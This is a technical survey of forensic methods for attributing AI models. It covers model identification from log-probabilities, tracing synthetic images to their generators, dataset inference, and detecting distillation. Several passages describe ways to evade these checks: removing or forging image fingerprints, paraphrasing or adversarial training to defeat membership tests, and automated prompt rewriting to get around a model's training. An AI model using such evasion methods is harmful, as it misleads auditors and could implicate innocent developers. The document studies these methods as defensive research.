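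The examiner can separate less similar models with only part of the ranking. For a version of Pythia 70M trained on slightly different data, the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out half of the rankings. In a single test of Olmo 3 8B against its instruction-tuned version, it took the top 2,481. If an interface lets users ban tokens, the examiner could build such a list by repeatedly banning the most probable token and asking for the next one. But when Carlini and colleagues wrote, OpenAI let users adjust at most 300 tokens per request.

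Finlayson and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for an attacker to construct a matrix that allows a given set of rankings, meaning the task is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof uses the case d = 2, where each token is a point on a plane. When the points are projected onto a rotating line, their order changes by one swap at a time. Deciding whether a given sequence of orders could come from a real arrangement of points is already known to be hard, and a fast method for constructing the matrix would solve that problem.

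This result covers only forged weights. Someone might still be able to produce a single false ranking that passes the test without reconstructing W, and nobody has shown that this is hard. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, so the matrices of trained models could be easier to forge. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and d = 64, gradient descent usually failed to fit a matrix to more than 50 rankings. Three attempts with 48 rankings succeeded, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original matrix.

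Full rankings also leak information about W. Using them, Finlayson and colleagues approximated Pythia 70M's last layer, but not accurately enough to forge the signature. They suggest that services return only the top d tokens, which was enough to tell all but extremely similar models apart without revealing W accurately.

### Which services return log-probabilities

Few services return enough information to run any of these tests without logit bias. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, each a model offered by a particular host. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight, and the other hosts 20. Most of the models that returned log-probabilities were open ones such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

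Newer closed models don't consistently provide log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the companies that document access to up to 20 log-probabilities, but the documented feature may not work with every model. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that Google's service had started rejecting requests that previously worked. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

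OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned log-probabilities since o1-preview, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Turning reasoning off restores them for some models. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got 20 log-probabilities per token from GPT-5.4 this way, but had trouble with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page states only that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these user reports, so an examiner has to test each model directly.

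Even a short list of log-probabilities can show that a service has changed. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request one token of output and compare the average log-probabilities from two periods. In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't show whether the host changed the model, the hidden prompt or the hardware.

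## Attributing synthetic images to the model that made them

An examiner investigating a synthetic image often has only the image. They can't send the generator chosen inputs, and they usually don't know which prompt or settings produced the picture, so they have to look for traces that a generator leaves in everything it makes and compare them with traces in images of known origin.

An examiner may want to show that an image is synthetic, that it came from a particular type of generator, or that it came from a specific model. These claims need different evidence. A trace that all generators leave would show that an image is synthetic but wouldn't help identify which generator made it.

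### Where the traces come from

Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, which can leave a regular pattern. Suppose a network doubles the length of a row of 1s by inserting a 0 after each 1. It then replaces every number with a weighted sum, multiplying the number itself by 0.5 and each of its two neighbors by 0.3. Each 1 becomes 0.5 and each 0 becomes 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so an area that should be flat alternates between two values. Later layers can hide most of this pattern, but the same weights process every picture, so whatever remains appears in all of them.

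Patterns this fine are in the high spatial frequencies, the detail that changes quickly from one pixel to the next. Their exact form depends on the network's design and its learned weights. In *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared fingerprints by eye and found that the types of layers and their arrangement mattered most. Training starts from random weights, so two networks of the same design can also leave different traces.

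### Averaging the noise

Investigators can often match a photograph to the camera that took it, because tiny manufacturing flaws in the sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied this technique to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading type of image generator. A GAN learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The method has three steps:

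1. Apply a noise-removing filter f to each image X from a known generator, and keep what the filter removed: R = X − f(X).
2. Average these residuals over N images to get the generator's fingerprint.
3. Calculate the residual of the image under examination, and choose the generator with the closest fingerprint.

The method assumes that each residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint and random noise, R = F + W. Averaging N residuals leaves F unchanged but shrinks independent noise by a factor of √N. With the 512 images that Marra and colleagues used, the noise falls to about 1/23 of its original size.

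The test covered 22 sources: 20 sets of GAN images, from three designs, and two real cameras. The method picked the right source for 90.3% of images, and for 90.1% after very light JPEG compression. Residuals also matched the fingerprints of other networks of the same design, though more weakly. The main confusion was between two versions of StarGAN, one for making faces male and one for making them smile. StarGAN uses a single set of weights for all its tasks, so these were two settings of the same model.

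Klier and Baier (2026) found that the noise in AI-generated images is not mainly additive, which challenges the assumption made in earlier work. Averaging can still produce a useful fingerprint, but it will miss any part of the trace that varies with the image's content.

### Telling nearly identical GANs apart

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the fixed filter with a neural network trained to identify an image's source. They trained it on 100,000 images per source and tested it on another 10,000. The possible sources were real photographs and four GAN designs. The network was right 99.4% of the time on faces and 98.6% on bedrooms, compared with 86.6% and 67.8% for averaged residuals.

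Yu and colleagues then tested GANs that were more alike. They trained ten networks of one design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting values, and the classifier still matched 99.1% of face images to the right network. Accuracy was just as high for GANs whose training sets overlapped almost completely, including a pair whose sets differed by one picture. They argue that one different picture changes one training step, which changes every later step. When they repeated a training run with the same starting values, the classifier could not tell the two networks apart.

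The trace doesn't seem to come from visible mistakes, because accuracy was equally high on the most realistic tenth of the images. It also appears throughout the picture, since patches of 24 × 24 pixels were enough for 99.2% accuracy on faces, although bedrooms needed larger patches.

Ordinary image processing was much more of a problem. The table shows the results for faces, with ten GANs and real photographs as the possible sources. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

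| Change to the image | Original classifier | After retraining on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| Cropping | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| New lighting | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Random combination | 19.3% | 72.6% |

Changing the lighting did little damage because it mostly affects low frequencies. Retraining helped a lot, but Yu and colleagues assumed the examiner knew which kind of change to train for.

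### Shared decoders, fine-tuned variants and prompts

Most recent open generators are latent diffusion models. They start with a small array of random numbers, remove noise from it in steps, and use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses images and the other reconstructs them. Developers often reuse an existing autoencoder, and fine-tuning usually doesn't change it, so many models share the same decoder.

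Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, found that models with the same decoder can still leave different traces. Their method, Raw-Patch Attribution, cuts an image into patches of 64 × 64 pixels, has a small neural network score every candidate generator for each patch, and averages the scores. They trained it on 750 images per generator:

- On DRAGON, a collection of images from 25 generators given the same prompts, accuracy was 98.9%. The best of four earlier methods reached 62.0%.
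- On OpenFake, a more varied collection from 27 open and commercial generators, accuracy was 95.0%.

About ten of DRAGON's generators share one decoder. A classifier that recognized only decoders would guess among those ten, so its accuracy could not exceed about 64%. The method's accuracy above that level must come from something else, but not necessarily from the models' weights. DRAGON uses one group of settings per generator, and Livne and colleagues note that choices such as the number of noise-removal steps could account for part of the fingerprint. Nobody has tested whether the method still recognizes a model after a user changes these settings.

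Prompts cause a different problem because they let one generator draw almost anything. A classifier trained on a generator's cat pictures may learn how that generator draws cats. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with about 640,000 images covering ten subjects. The synthetic images came from 31 generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. When 13 attribution methods were trained on all the subjects, their average accuracy was 90.4%. When they were trained only on cats, human faces or bedrooms and tested on the other subjects, the average fell to 45.6%. They did better on subjects that resembled the training pictures. *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) describes the same risk for methods that compare an image with labeled examples, since two images may look alike because of what they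 show.

By contrast, it is hard to tell from an image which language model wrote its prompt. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe the same photographs and gave the descriptions to image generators. A text classifier identified which model wrote a description 99.7% of the time. An image classifier given only the generated images was right at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

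### Generators missing from the list

New generators appear constantly, so an examiner's list of generators will always be incomplete. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), most earlier work on open-set attribution dealt with GANs or identified only the generator's architecture. Studies often confuse closed-set and open-set tests, according to *Proto-LeakNet* (2025).

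Livne and colleagues tested whether their classifier could reject images from unfamiliar generators by training it on 17 of OpenFake's generators and holding out the other ten. They repeated this with five random selections. The classifier answers "unknown" when its confidence is below a threshold, set to accept 95% of images from known generators. The table shows how often the classifier correctly rejected images from selected held-out generators.

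| Held-out generator | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut, a fine-tuned variant | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Across the held-out generators, the classifier rejected only about half of the images and attributed the rest to the wrong model. The overall AUC of 0.90 does not show this because it averages over every threshold. Many of the failures involved fine-tuned variants, which the classifier mistook for a related model on its list. The results for DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are more worrying, since neither has an obvious relative on the list.

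*Face-trace* (2026) describes a method that groups rejected images of synthetic faces to discover new generators. Livne and colleagues grouped images from their ten held-out generators without labels. Each group came mostly from one generator, and the main error was merging images from closely related generators. An examiner with a few labeled images from a new generator can then add it to the list of known generators. With ten labeled images from each of nine generators in another collection, accuracy was about 72%.

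### Resizing, compression and social media

Processing an image often removes the fine detail that attribution relies on. Mou and colleagues measured how this affects attribution among their 31 generators, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The last column shows Omni-DFA, the method that held up best.

| Change to the image | Average of 13 methods | Omni-DFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 97.2% |
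| Shrinking to half size | 80.5% | 96.4% |
| Shrinking to quarter size | 59.5% | 79.0% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 45.8% | 96.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 36.3% | 83.8% |
| Moderate blur | 42.1% | 95.6% |
| Heavy blur | 19.4% | 89.0% |

Mou and colleagues attribute Omni-DFA's advantage partly to data augmentation (adding altered pictures to the training set). But Omni-DFA was only 39.8% accurate when trained on one subject and tested on others, so a method that copes with compression may still depend heavily on the images' subject.

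Livne and colleagues found that training on altered images changes which traces a classifier uses. When they filtered out the upper half of the frequencies in the DRAGON images, their original classifier's accuracy fell to 13.8%, while a version trained on compressed, blurred and resized images was still 83.3% accurate. This version had learned to use coarser patterns, and its accuracy on unaltered images was less than one percentage point lower than the original's.

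If the suspected model's autoencoder is public, an examiner can use it directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, rely on the fact that an image responds differently to the autoencoder that produced it than to an unrelated one. Their method, SpCon, works as follows:

1. Pass the image through the autoencoder and record how each pixel changes.
2. Pass the result through again and record the second set of changes.
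3. Split both sets into 16 frequency bands for each of the three color channels.
4. For each band, calculate z = ln(E₁ / E₂), where E₁ and E₂ measure the size of the first and second changes.
5. Compare the 48 values of z with those of 100 images known to come from the model.

If E₁ is 8 and E₂ is 2, then z = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Processing that doubled both would leave z the same, but it would make the size of the first change misleading on its own. Real processing rarely affects both equally, but the ratio still varies less than E₁ or E₂ alone. An older method, AEDR, also compares two passes but summarizes the whole image in one ratio, so it can't separate the frequencies that processing has damaged from the rest.

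Wang and colleagues tested seven generators. In one version of SpCon, the examiner has sample images only from the suspected model, while in another they also have samples from every other possible source. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the image | AEDR | SpCon, suspected model only | SpCon, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
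| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Strong noise | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Shrinking by one-eighth | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Rotating by up to 2° | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cropping to five-eighths of each side | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Telegram, WeChat and Facebook (average) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

On the social-media images, SpCon did better than AEDR only when it had samples from other sources. An examiner who doesn't know the other possible sources should therefore expect results closer to the middle column. (In a third version, samples from unrelated sources were enough to raise the average to 0.94.)

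When the examiner had to pick one of the seven generators, accuracy fell from 99.8% on untouched images to 87.2% on those from social media. Several edits in a row did far more damage. With samples from all sources, the AUC was 0.98 after one edit, 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. A picture that several people have cropped, resized and reposted may therefore contain almost no usable evidence. SpCon also can't reliably separate models that share an autoencoder, even in unedited images.

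### Removed and forged traces

In *Smudged Fingerprints* (2025), Yao and Juarez tested 14 fingerprinting methods on 12 generators to see whether an adversary could remove these traces or make an image appear to come from another model. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, removal often succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the generator. Simple attacks that required no such knowledge succeeded just over 50% of the time.

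Forgery was less successful, but half of the generators were vulnerable to it, the technology news site DIGIT reported. People couldn't see any of the alterations. No attribution method was both highly accurate and resistant to every attack. Forgery is the more serious problem for an accusation because it can cause an innocent developer to be blamed, whereas removal leaves the image without a known source.

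The newer methods have had less scrutiny. SpCon's AUC stayed above 0.94 when Wang and colleagues attacked it with small, deliberate changes, but they were testing their own method. Livne and colleagues did not test theirs against an adversary, but they did transfer fine detail from synthetic images to real photographs to find out what their classifier was using. The stronger the transferred detail, the more often the classifier attributed the photographs to the generator that the detail came from. The trace it recognizes therefore does not depend on the picture's content, and someone else could copy it.

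### Synthetic image, architecture or exact model

An image can still be detectable as synthetic after processing that makes its exact source hard to identify. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports that accuracy at separating real from synthetic images stayed above 92% even at JPEG quality 30, though the test covered only two generators and had only two possible answers. An attribution method can't replace such a detector. Livne and colleagues' classifier, for example, has no category for real photographs, so it assigns every photograph to some generator.

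A classifier that names an architecture may have learned to recognize only particular models. Yang, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers on real photographs and face images from four GAN designs, then tested them on bedroom images, using GANs of the same four designs trained on bedroom pictures. The accuracy of Yu and colleagues' classifier fell from 99.4% to 65.2%, and that of a method using averaged residuals fell from 92.2% to 18.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Yang, Cao and colleagues' own method, which tries to separate the fingerprint from the content, did best on the bedroom images at 78.7%. The new GANs differed in both their weights and the content of their images, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered more.

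Family resemblance is more reliable when models share weights or a decoder. About 85% of Livne and colleagues' attribution errors on their two main collections were mix-ups between members of the same family or neighboring versions of Stable Diffusion. Their clustering also grouped HiDream, which reuses Flux's autoencoder, with the Flux models. An examiner can therefore be more confident that an image came from "a Flux-type model" than from "Flux.1 Dev", provided the list of candidate models includes the right family.

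The evidence supports naming an exact model only when the image is nearly untouched, the true source is on the list of candidate models, and the examiner has samples made with similar settings. Several images from the same source would help average out random errors, but not if the source is missing from the list. The classifier could then make the same mistake on every image, as it did on nearly all those from Midjourney 6.

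## Evidence that a model learned from a private training set

The owner of a private dataset can look for signs that a suspect model learned from it, either directly or by copying a model that did. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed a test for classifiers that compares the owner's training examples with similar examples not used to train the source model. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from its training examples, so they usually end up farther from the boundary than unseen examples. A copy can inherit this difference because it learns to imitate the source model's decisions.

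IPGuard and similar methods work only if the copy's decision boundary is in nearly the same place as the source's. Dataset inference only needs the private examples to be unusually far from the copy's boundary, so it can also work on copies trained from scratch. But a positive result doesn't show whether someone copied the model or took the data.

### Why many weak signals add up

An older technique, membership inference, is used to test whether a model trained on one particular example. This is difficult because distances from the boundary vary so much between examples. Suppose the average distance is 5.5 for training pictures and 5.0 for unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best rule for a single picture is to guess "training" if its distance is above 5.25, which is right only 60% of the time.

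Dataset inference compares the averages of two groups instead. With n pictures in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), so the same gap of 0.5 becomes clearer as n grows:

| Pictures in each group | Standard error | Typical z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |

Maini and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear classifier. Each input contains a useful signal and D random noise values, each with variance σ². The classifier's weights include the sum of the noise from all m training examples. When the classifier is run on a training example, that example's noise matches its own contribution to the sum, which raises the margin by Dσ² on average. The noise from the other examples makes the margin vary, with a standard deviation of about σ²√(mD).

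The advantage of a training example is therefore only √(D/m) standard deviations, which shrinks as the training set grows. With 50,000 training examples and D = 900, membership inference is right about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Dataset inference averages over the whole training set, which cancels the effect of m. Its error rate is:

Φ(−√D / (2√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and for D = 900 the error rate is about 10⁻²⁶.

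This result assumes that the owner tests all m training examples. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, derive the false positive rate when the owner reveals only k of them:

Φ(−√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

With k = 50 and the other numbers unchanged, the rate is 37%, so the theorem can't explain why 50 examples were enough in the experiments. Deep networks probably memorize their training data much more than a linear classifier that sees each example once.

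### How the test works

The owner needs some private training examples and some public examples from the same distribution that the source never trained on.

1. Estimate how far each example is from the source's boundary. An examiner with access to the weights can use gradient descent to find the smallest change that produces each of the other classes. An examiner who sees only labels can add noise in a random direction, step by step, until the label changes. Maini and colleagues repeat this random walk 30 times per picture.
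2. Train a small network, called a regressor, to turn the 30 distances into a score that is low for private examples and high for public ones.
3. Measure the same distances on the suspect model, using a few private and public examples, and calculate their scores.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the private examples have a significantly lower average score. If they don't, the result is inconclusive.

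The random walk usually worked better than gradient descent, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds small pockets of adversarial examples, which exist even near training pictures, while random walks measure a more typical distance. Testing 100 examples with the random walk takes up to 30,000 queries.

### Results on four image collections

The table shows approximate p-values from random walks with only ten private examples. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

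| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Different network trained on the private data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |
| Distilled with the private data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| Distilled with synthetic pictures only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extracted from labels | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Extracted from probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
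| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 | 0.1 |

For most kinds of copy, Maini and colleagues reached a p-value below 0.01 with fewer than 50 private examples. They describe this as more than 99% confidence, by which they mean an intended false positive rate of at most 1%. Extracted copies were hardest to detect on CIFAR-100, where ten examples weren't enough.

On ImageNet, the test flagged two public networks, AlexNet and Inception V3, with p-values of about 0.001 or lower from ten examples. These detections were correct because both networks had trained on the same images as the source model, though neither was a copy of it. The experiment included no network trained on other data, so it doesn't show how often the method wrongly flags such networks.

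The test can also detect a model trained on only part of the private set. In another SVHN experiment, Maini and colleagues trained models on a separate set of pictures plus varying amounts of the private set. Testing with ten examples gave a p-value below 0.01 when the training data included 30% or more of the private set, and 0.31 when it included none.

### False accusations and missed copies

Szyller and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-10's training images in half, then trained the source model on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten private examples, the test wrongly flagged the independent model, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ on CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Using more private examples strengthened the false positive.

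The original CIFAR experiments didn't reveal this problem because their independent model was trained on the same public pictures that the regressor treated as unseen. Any difference in distance would therefore count against an accusation. The SVHN experiment with no overlap avoided this flaw and still didn't flag the independent model, so false accusations aren't inevitable.

It is surprising that the independent CIFAR-10 model was flagged, because it had seen neither the private pictures nor the public ones. If both groups were random samples from one distribution, the model's average distances for them should have been about the same. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have similar margins, which would make a source and an independent model hard to tell apart. But that doesn't explain why the independent model's distances differed between the two groups. The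 groups may have differed in some subtle way that had nothing to do with training. Using a larger regressor and training it on more varied data didn't solve the problem.

The test can also miss real copies. Szyller and colleagues trained models on the private data using adversarial training, which makes a classifier's answers more stable under noise. The p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, too high to support an accusation. Evading detection this way reduced accuracy considerably, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. The test still failed to detect the copies when it used longer random walks.

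Running the test also reveals some of the private data to the host, which may be acceptable for ordinary photographs but not for medical records. Szyller and colleagues' analysis suggests that the test could need many examples.

### Membership tests for language models

For language models, membership tests usually rely on the probability a model gives to a text instead of the text's distance from a decision boundary. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, but also to simple, predictable text. The Min-K% Prob test therefore uses only the least probable tokens in a passage, which should have higher probabilities if the model trained on that passage.

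*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated how well tests can detect whether a model trained on a given text. One such test, Min-K% Prob, had an AUC of about 0.7 at separating Wikipedia articles that the Pythia models had trained on from articles written in 2023 or later. When both groups came from the same period, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.7 again when it compared the newer articles with older Wikipedia text that the models had never trained on, so the test was detecting the age of the text.

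Their own method combines 52 membership tests, many of them variations on the same idea. The owner supplies texts that the model may have trained on and comparable texts that it can't have seen. A linear regression on one part of each group learns how much weight to give each test, and a t-test compares the scores of the remaining texts. The researchers repeat this with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

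p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

They flag the model if p is below 0.1. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because if all ten splits gave the same p-value, that value would have to be about 0.01 or lower for them to flag the model.

With 1,000 texts per group, the method detected all 20 parts of the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. About 100 texts were enough for more than half. It flagged none of the 20 comparisons between two groups of unseen texts, but with so few comparisons, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Detection was easier for larger models, which memorize more.

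The method needs the probability of every token in a supplied text, which most services don't reveal. Maini and colleagues suggest that a court or another trusted third party could obtain these probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need them, but it isn't meant for cases where the developer used fewer than half of the texts. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its outputs change on the rest. The change is larger if the model has already trained on the dataset. This works only if the host lets customers fine-tune the model.

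### The held-out data problem

The comparison texts must match the suspected texts in everything except whether the model trained on them. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts for comparison, but published chapters have usually had more editing. Combining many texts makes even a slight mismatch look significant. If two groups of 1,000 texts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation for a reason unrelated to training, the typical p-value is 0.013.

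Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, found that dataset inference can give false positives even when all the texts come from one blogger. They shuffled the blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and compared two groups of the remaining posts. The model had trained on neither group, but the test falsely indicated that it had, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took ten or more.

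The two groups were so alike that a classifier trained to separate them had an AUC of only 52% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the posts' topics and vocabulary. The t-test probably contributes to the problem by treating passages as independent, even though passages from the same post are similar.

Their solution is to generate the comparison texts:

1. Cut the suspected texts into snippets and set some aside.
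2. Train a language model to complete the other snippets from their openings.
3. Have this model write new endings for the snippets that were set aside, and compare these with the real endings.
4. Train one classifier to separate real from generated endings using the text alone, and another using both the text and the suspect's membership scores.
5. Flag the suspect only if the second classifier does significantly better.

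Training a dedicated generator was necessary because GPT-4's rewrites were too easy to recognize. They overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", and a classifier could separate them from the originals with an AUC of 99%.

The last two steps are meant to separate the effect of training from the difference between real and generated text. Zhao and colleagues report that the method detected training data with high confidence and few false positives. But the method assumes that the text classifier detects every relevant difference between the two kinds of text. If the suspect model's probabilities reveal a difference that the text classifier does not detect, the second classifier will do better even if the suspect model was not trained on the private set.

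### Estimating how much of a dataset a model used

In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (June 2026), Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues introduced a method that estimates what share of a dataset a model was trained on. It doesn't require real held-out data or shadow models, which an examiner trains to imitate the model being examined. They tested it only on image generators, so it hasn't yet been shown to work on text.

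The examiner uses a different type of generator to make a variation of each suspected image, and treats the variations as images that the suspect never trained on. The suspected images also go through the generator's autoencoder, so that both groups have the same processing traces. The examiner then calculates several membership scores for every image. The distribution of scores s among the suspected images should be a mixture:

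p_U(s) = π p_M(s) + (1 − π) p_N(s)

Here π is the share of the suspected images that the model trained on, p_M is the distribution of scores for those images, and p_N is the distribution for images it didn't train on. The variations provide an estimate of p_N. Suppose 40% of the variations have very low scores, but only 10% of the suspected images do. About 40% of the unused images would also have very low scores, so unused images can make up at most a quarter of the suspected set. The model must therefore have trained on at least 75% of the set.

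With 1,000 images, the lowest average error was about 6 percentage points, for the generator RAR-XXL. The process took 42.5 minutes on one processor, compared with over 1,500 hours to train a single shadow model. For the one diffusion model tested, the average error was 22 to 28 points, depending on the estimation method, which could make light use of a dataset look like heavy use. Passing the suspected images through the autoencoder made the estimates for this model worse.

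Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the model used none of the images, reasoning that existing dataset inference methods already cover it. But those methods normally need held-out data, which their method is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiments don't show how often the method reports substantial use when the true share is zero, which an innocent developer would want to know.

### Membership evidence in copyright disputes

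Courts have rarely had to assess this kind of evidence. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a dispute over training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions. They argue that technical evidence would matter more if a developer denied using a text, but that such a developer could paraphrase the text before training on it.

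They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on five collections of text, using either the originals or paraphrases. The table shows the results with LoRA, averaged over eight membership tests.

| Training text | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 4–6% |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 2–3% |
| Paraphrased, with names, numbers and dates removed | 0.52–0.55 | 1–2% |

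The models trained on paraphrases still answered questions about the material roughly as well as those trained on the originals. With full fine-tuning, the AUC for membership inference stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough to be used as evidence on its own.

That conclusion is well supported for single texts. Even with the original wording, the tests missed about 95% of training texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret because a low score is partly correct, since the model never trained on the original wording. Whether training on a paraphrase infringes copyright is a legal question that a membership test can't settle.

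The study doesn't test dataset inference, but its results don't rule it out. If the scores follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.58 means that the average scores for training and unseen texts differ by about 0.29 standard deviations. Comparing 200 texts of each kind would typically give a p-value of about 0.002. An author who suspects that many of their texts were used for training might therefore have useful evidence even after paraphrasing, but only with suitable comparison texts.

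A poor choice of comparison texts can reverse the result. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on paraphrased conversations between doctors and patients. They imagined a developer who claimed to have used only synthetic conversations written by ChatGPT. The membership scores supported the false claim because the synthetic text was simpler and the model assigned it a higher probability.

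Their alternative has the model generate text freely and compares its meaning and word choice with the owner's data. Distinctive words such as "ChatDoctor" and "query" still appeared after paraphrasing or distillation. Huang and colleagues report that the method outperformed membership tests on medical and legal data. However, they define an innocent model as one trained on data from a different distribution. A model trained on similar conversations licensed from another clinic might not fit that definition, and could be falsely flagged as Szyller and colleagues' independent classifier was.

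## Signs that a language model was trained on a rival's outputs

Some developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may share none of the teacher's weights, and provenance tests can't distinguish this kind of training, called distillation, from building directly on the teacher's weights. Researchers have therefore looked for traits that pass from teacher to student through text alone.

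### What a student picks up

A student model learns from a teacher model's reply by raising the probability of every token in it, which makes the student more likely to copy the reply's wording, layout and mistakes. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted stock phrases in 200 math answers from each of several models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. A student could inherit any of these habits, as well as its teacher's reasoning style or even its teacher's name.

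A model can also acquire these signs innocently. Two models that learned from the same web pages may explain things in similar ways. People post chatbots' replies online, so a developer who collects web pages will also collect text from ChatGPT without sending it a query. Many developers also use the same public training sets, and some of these, such as Alpaca, consist of a large model's replies. A model trained on Alpaca did learn from a rival's outputs, but indirectly, and its developer may never have agreed to the rival's terms of service.

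### A model that gives a rival's name

The best-known sign of distillation is a model that claims to be another developer's. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how easily they could make models do this. They started with 50 prompts about details such as a model's developer and location, then used a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's training. Another language model judged whether the replies contradicted the facts.

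DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max made identity errors most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao made almost none. DeepSeek-V3's responses contradicted its identity in 34% of attempts and identified it as another known model in 25%. But when Lee and colleagues counted only errors in response to prompts without identity-related words, the rate fell to 7%. Many of the prompts with such words may have suggested the wrong answer.

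Their comparison of base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) with finished chat versions is more revealing. The table shows how often each claimed to be another known model.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
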